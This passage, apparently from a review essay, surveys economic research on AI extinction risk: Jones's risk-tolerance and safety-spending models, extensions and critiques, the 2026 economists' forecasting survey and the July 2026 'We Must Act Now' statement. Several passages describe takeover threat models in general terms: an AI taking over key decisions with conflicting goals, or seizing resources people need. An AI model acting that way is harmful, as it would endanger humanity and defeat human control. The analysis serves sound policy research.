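When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound. At γ = 2 it equals 7 − 1/c, which gives 6 today and 7 at infinite consumption, so even a singularity makes a year of life only one sixth better. Someone choosing between today's consumption forever and a gamble on infinite consumption would accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven, about 14 percent.

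Jones's second model lowers that limit further. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption still grows at 2 percent a year, which provides half of the discounted gain from infinite consumption. The largest acceptable risk therefore falls by half, to 7.1 percent. The table gives the limits for other cases. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

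| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because the value of additional years of life isn't capped, as the value of additional consumption is. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Valuing future people more highly makes a planner more cautious if AI brings only consumption, since extinction destroys more, but much more willing to accept risk if AI also extends lives. With γ = 2, infinite consumption, longer lives and very little discounting, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent.

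Some of that gain comes from a larger population, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while deaths fall. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, let AI raise population growth directly and tried several ways of valuing a larger population. The acceptable risk ranged from 8 to 52 percent. Readers who don't think creating more people makes up for a risk to those already alive have reason to give the longer-life results less weight.

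The evidence on risk aversion (γ) is less settled than Jones's preference for values of 2 or more suggests. At NBER's 2025 Summer Institute, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noted in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At such values utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and points out that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. Neither body of evidence comes from choices about extinction or about incomes 50 times higher than today's, so applying either requires a long extrapolation.

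### How much to spend on safety

In the last chapter of the 2026 volume, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people might reasonably pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

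Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a death rate of 0.44 percent, he found that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

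In the chapter's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending, x, over a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't. The person should spend until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

where V is the utility of the rest of life and β discounts it. The last dollar spent on safety then does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. Jones varied the main assumptions in 10 million simulations.

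| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

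Under the baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. It stays above 5 percent when the assumptions are changed one at a time. The average across the simulations is 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent is justified in 65 percent of the simulations. The best amount is zero in 33 percent of them, usually because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent.

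These percentages look too high on the chapter's own figures, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model uses ten-year blocks for income but single years of consumption for the value of life.

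When both are in the same units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the corrected optimum is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equations, so their results are probably too high as well. The $100,000 calculation still holds, but it measures what people would pay to remove the whole risk, which no one knows how to do. Agrawal and colleagues give the baseline figure as around 16 percent in their introduction to the volume.

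### Where the risk figures come from

The correction makes the size of the risk even more important, and neither paper has a firm basis for its estimate. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". In the chapter, he presents 1 percent as conservative, citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

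Lashkari doubted that the survey could be relied on much, because people handle small probabilities badly and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He also quoted critics who said that people already worried about extinction had funded and worded the survey. He suggested treating the probability itself as unknown and choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. This would make the planner more cautious, but someone would still have to decide which estimates are plausible.

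Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business tried to break the risk into parts. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the common shorthand p(doom) for the probability of an AI catastrophe:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare. The last term covers the case where the AI's goals are right at first but, with probability p₄, it fails to correct them as circumstances change. If every probability is one half, p(doom) is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose illustrative numbers to match published guesses that run from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent.

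Their model differs from Jones's mainly in its fourth probability. Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start, whereas in their model catastrophe can come much later. In one version, the yearly danger grows with consumption, because rapid growth has side effects, such as pollution, that the AI ignores. They find that a planner with bounded utility would pay a great deal to remove the risk, and might forgo transformative AI if some risk remained. With unbounded utility, the gains can outweigh the danger, as in Jones's model, though the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

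Their comparison depends on the strong assumption that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. If growth could be much faster with people still in charge, developing AI would look considerably better than it does in their model.

### One planner, many developers

Jones's planner acts for everyone, but in practice companies and governments compete. Growiec and Prettner expect a few company heads or political leaders to make the decision, and they suspect that such people fear extinction less than most. Competition could also push a cautious leader to take the risk. Jones recognises the problem and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but neither of his models includes rival developers.

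In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025), the published discussant of Jones's chapter, thought his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, seemed "incontrovertible". But she also looked at what governments actually spend. She estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence, which reduced the chance of losing its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of roughly $750,000 per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. The public may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge.

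Any country that pays for asteroid defence also protects countries that pay nothing, and Chevalier expects this free-riding to be worse for AI. If one country slows its AI development for safety, others have an economic reason to speed up. Her figures are rough, but they show how far Jones's recommendation is from anything governments have done about a comparable danger, though governments weren't necessarily right to spend so little.

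Joshua Gans, a co-editor of the 2019 volume, was more sceptical. In *i think we will be ok*, a blog post about the Stanford conference, he wrote that Jones's paper was at the centre of the discussion of extinction there. He argued that people will not slow AI down because it is too valuable, and that a superintelligence would therefore have no reason to see them as a threat. This addresses only one version of the danger. Growiec and Prettner describe another, in which an AI without fear or hostility could cause extinction because it has a use for the energy and materials that people need to live.

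### Pausing and learning

*The AI Dilemma* also leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Tom Houlden, whom Jones thanks for comments, added this option in a post on an effective altruism (EA) forum, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024). In his model, the economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and the risk builds up over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth while the AI is on and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, ordinary growth alone shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

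Houlden then supposed that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and that AI would produce 30 percent growth once it was running. In most of his cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed that growth. In the most favourable case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent.

He also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results favoured a pause only when safety improved quickly and the planner either discounted the future very little or had a utility function with little curvature. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error that had made the program return suboptimal solutions. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in more cases.

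His model assumes that a pause makes AI safer, and he notes that this would require safety research during the pause. The model leaves out a separate benefit of pausing, the chance to learn how dangerous AI is before making an irreversible decision. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that irreversibility can justify adopting a transformative technology later. Lashkari raised the same point about Jones's chapter, where the person spends once and learns nothing along the way.

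Waiting has dangers too if other risky technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which an economy that stops developing is perfectly safe. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Below a certain rate of progress, going faster raises consumption and lowers total risk. This is a reason to compare a pause with the dangers people already face, although it doesn't show that AI development is below that rate.

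### What the series contributed

*The AI Dilemma* is loosely linked to NBER's conferences. The Markus' Academy summary of the Princeton lecture already describes two models in which a planner decides whether to use AI. Jones left the first model's results unchanged between the conference draft and the working paper. In the working paper, he thanked participants in the NBER AI conference and several other seminars. The conference may have improved the paper, but he had its central results beforehand.

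The method is older still, since Jones had studied the trade-off between growth and deadly technologies in a 2016 article, and Richard Posner (2004) and Jason Matheny (2007) had used the value of life to argue for spending on existential risks. The spending chapter is more closely tied to the series because it appeared in an NBER volume with an assigned discussant. But Jones's draft of 26 January 2025, eight months before the Stanford conference, already contained the Covid comparison and the $100,000 calculation.

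The publication of Jones's article in *American Economic Review: Insights* is good evidence that extinction had become an acceptable subject for a leading economics journal. The journal had published Acemoglu and Lensman's paper on regulating transformative technologies in the previous issue, so Jones's article was not an exception. Its subject codes cover consumer theory, risk, project evaluation, welfare and innovation, all standard parts of economics. Jones does not estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, so the editors and referees could accept the article without believing that outcome is likely.

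Few economists have built on either paper so far. Growiec and Prettner wrote the most substantial extension of Jones's approach, with funding from a Polish science grant. They discussed it at a Centre for Economic Policy Research workshop in Paris and thank Jones, Korinek and Trammell for comments. Houlden and harsimony published their extensions on blogs and forums, where people were already debating extinction before Jones wrote about it. EconPapers listed two citations of Jones's chapter by June 2026, though the book was then less than a year old.

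## What economists forecast, and the charge that they discount radical outcomes

Critics of the economics profession, including some economists and people who work on AI safety, see the thin response to Jones's papers as part of a wider pattern. They say that most economists treat AI as an ordinary tool, assume that human labour will stay scarce, and so leave explosive growth and extinction out of their work. These two omissions are separate, since an economist could expect explosive growth and think the danger small, or expect slow growth and still fear that people will lose control of a powerful AI.

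### The charge

The critics' argument about growth concerns how economists divide inputs into labour and capital. Economists are used to capital that needs people to run it, such as a machine tool. The critics have in mind an AGI that can found a company, do research, learn new skills and operate robots. Factories could produce it like capital, but it would do the work of labour. The critics say that economists who classify it as capital keep assumptions that no longer hold.

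The critics combine two familiar findings. A growing workforce doesn't run out of work, because people keep finding new things worth doing, and manufactured goods usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. If both were true of AGI, each additional system would make the next one cheaper to build without making it less useful, and the market would keep expanding instead of levelling off. The critics cite as a precedent the human population, which grew from a few thousand to 8 billion, and machines can multiply much faster than people.

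This goes too far as a criticism of economic theory. A market can balance supply and demand every day while it grows, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow the expansion. Trammell and Korinek's models of automated production also already include the feedback the critics describe. The complaint makes more sense as one about professional habits. Economists have spent two centuries correctly telling a worried public that machines do not destroy jobs overall, which makes an exception hard for them to accept. Trammell similarly guessed that fear of colleagues' reactions had muted the 2019 growth chapter.

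The argument about catastrophe concerns trade. Introductory economics courses teach that two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at producing everything. That result assumes each party respects the other's property. A party strong enough to take what it wants may do better by taking it, as the history of colonialism shows. The gains from trade therefore offer people little protection against a far more capable AI with different aims.

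Economists could reply that they expect such AI to be a long way off. The critics answer that climate economists routinely consider the year 2100, and that anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as central to the economic future.

### The 2026 survey

The most detailed evidence on what economists expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued the results as a working paper, and NBER also released the paper in its own series.

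Participants judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. A capability counted only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants could assume businesses would be slow to use it.

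On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly US growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
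| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent, so they were clearly willing to imagine advanced AI. But even when they assumed that AI had overtaken people at most tasks by 2030, they expected growth two decades later to be no faster than in the boom after the Second World War. That supports the critics on growth, though the AI experts were cautious too. Their highest median growth forecast, 5.3 percent, is far below explosive growth.

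The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. This last reason is the weakest, because no economy has had machines that could replace most of its workers.

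The medians also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. Under rapid AI, the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent. When the researchers pooled the individual forecasts, the equivalent upper limit was 8.4 percent.

The sample is a weak guide to the views of the profession's leaders. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and fewer than 150 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists were from the "well-known" group, which included Nobel laureates, and participants were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little. Because the survey took about eight hours, those who finished it were probably more interested in AI than most economists, so the wider profession may be even more conservative. Karger and colleagues also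 suggest that the historical data shown beside the questions may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The forecast critics cite most often is lower than the survey's. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output from given quantities of labour and capital) by 0.5 to 0.7 percent over ten years. Karger and colleagues convert his estimate to about 0.07 percentage points a year.

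Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The average saving, after allowing for costs other than labour, was about 14.4 percent, which gives a total of 0.66 percent. He reached the lower end of the range by allowing for some of the tasks in that 4.6 percent being harder for AI to learn.

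By design, this calculation omits everything that could produce explosive growth. It uses AI's abilities as of the early 2020s, excludes faster scientific discovery, and relies on a formula suited to small changes. It is a reasonable way to estimate the first effects of a known technology, but it is almost no help in predicting the effects of AGI. The critics have a fair point that when a ten-year forecast depends on such a disputed assumption about technical progress, the assumption should be stated prominently.

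Acemoglu's figure is also low by economists' standards. The median economist in the survey expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, compared with a recent rate of just under 1 percent. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the forecast implies an effect about three times Acemoglu's estimate.

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom. In a model by Korinek, AGI raises growth to 18 percent a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. NBER released both as working papers, so economists would not have found a single view of advanced AI there.

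### A disagreement about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compares published forecasts and attributes that range to a disagreement "about the AI, not about the economics". Goldman Sachs economists had predicted 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek had predicted 2.8. People in the AI industry often expect far more. Dario Amodei, for example, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent. On this view, economists forecast the effects of AI much like today's, while insiders forecast the effects of AI that can do nearly everything, and each side would largely accept the other's conclusion if it accepted the premise.

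Cunningham's claim fits Acemoglu's paper well but fits the survey badly, because the economists there accepted a premise close to the insiders' and still forecast growth of about 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues tested the claim by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

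The quartiles show why the last figure is so small. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of between 6.7 and 20 percent. Because they expected rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts of growth under rapid AI varied by much more than that, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

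The test has weaknesses. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of them will happen as a dispute about economics. The effect is probably modest, because their median growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. More seriously, Cunningham was comparing economists with AI insiders, while these figures compare economists with one another. The survey's AI experts gave much the same odds on AI progress as the economists, so it seems to have included few of the insiders with the most radical expectations. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed them. The rapid scenario also stops in 2030. Respondents may disagree about whether AI then levels off or reaches superintelligence by 2035, and the test would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts for the 2040s as a disagreement about economics.

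Even so, several findings support the survey's interpretation. A related panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, considered the rapid scenario more likely than the main sample did but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Economists in the main survey also expected businesses to change gradually. Under rapid progress, they forecast that people would use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

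The assumption has a large effect. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI actually performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job. The survey's rapid scenario assumes AI more capable than this requires, yet the economists forecast less than a quarter as much growth. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for.

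Moll and Imas (2026), *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, is the clearest counterexample to Cunningham's view. They say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before thinking about growth rates. Annual growth of 4.7 percent doubles an economy in 15 years, while 16.6 percent makes it ten times as large.

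Moll and Imas list five conditions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Consumers must keep spending on automated goods instead of shifting to services that still need people or to scarce physical things. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much value. Finally, AI must automate research and make technology improve explosively.

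The second condition is the strongest of the five and is another form of the bottleneck argument from the growth models. The fifth seems stricter than theory requires, since Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone could raise growth dramatically. Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 14 percent, so the bet tests the most extreme predictions better than it tests their own baseline.

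*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also focuses mainly on bottlenecks. Its example is a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by about 4 percent by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Jones co-wrote the 2019 chapter on singularities, so unfamiliarity with the idea cannot explain this caution. Cunningham's explanation works for economists who assume that AI will stay close to its present abilities. But Jones, Moll and Imas take much stronger AI seriously, and they disagree with the insiders about how quickly it would transform the economy.

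### Forecasts of growth and fears of catastrophe

The survey provides much less evidence on the other half of the charge, that economists discount catastrophe. The outcomes that Karger and colleagues report in their main text range from growth and employment to electricity use and life satisfaction, but none concerns catastrophe. Existential risk appears only in participants' written reasons, as something that might reduce GDP. The growth forecasts don't measure beliefs about this risk either. Someone who gave extinction a 5 percent chance could submit the same median forecast as someone who gave it none, because a median is unaffected by how bad the unlikely outcomes are.

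Economists can partly defend their silence on extinction. They study how people allocate scarce resources, and they have no data on extinction and nothing to allocate after it. But they can still ask what reducing the risk is worth, as Jones's risk papers show. The subject does appear in official economics. In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible AI futures that included human extinction alongside a benign singularity and slightly faster growth.

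Defenders of the profession also point out that most academics in other fields are just as sceptical of superintelligence. This weakens the claim that economists are sceptical because of their training. It doesn't show that the scepticism is correct, and governments rely more on economists' advice than on that of most other academics.

### "We Must Act Now"

The most visible sign of change came on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a public statement on AI. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026). The first three had edited the 2026 volume, which makes the statement the closest link between the series and a public position taken by a large number of economists.

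The 88-word text begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

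The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control over AI. The organisers knew of these concerns, since the 2026 volume covers existential risk, and may have left them out to attract more signatures. Axios, in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, attributed the breadth of support to the statement's short and vague wording. Signatories included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, and their number approached 2,000 within days.

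The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* presented the signatures as a concession by sceptics. The signed statement supports a weaker conclusion, because a person can agree that AI "may" become radically more powerful while thinking it unlikely. Korinek stressed uncertainty, telling Lichtenberg (2026) of *Fortune* that "we are driving in the fog".

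Acemoglu signed, but for reasons that had little to do with faster growth. On X, he called the industry's pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and said that redirecting AI should be the first priority. An economist who expects small productivity gains has good reason to want this, because such gains would do little to make up for lost jobs.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the statement. He accepted that AI might have large effects and carry risks, but objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He objects to early regulation more than to the subject itself. The economic policy group that he and Valerie Ramey organise at Hoover has hosted a talk by Charles Jones on whether society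 is massively underinvesting in reducing AI's potential harms.

### Later surveys

Economists' tone has changed more clearly than their forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of *The New York Times*, who described the profession's earlier attitude to claims about AI as "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". In October 2026, the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026), 54 percent expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next decade. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. A "significant" gain could be half a percentage point a year, so these answers are compatible with the earlier survey's modest forecasts.

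Macroeconomists surveyed by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School expected ordinary growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in spending on AI.
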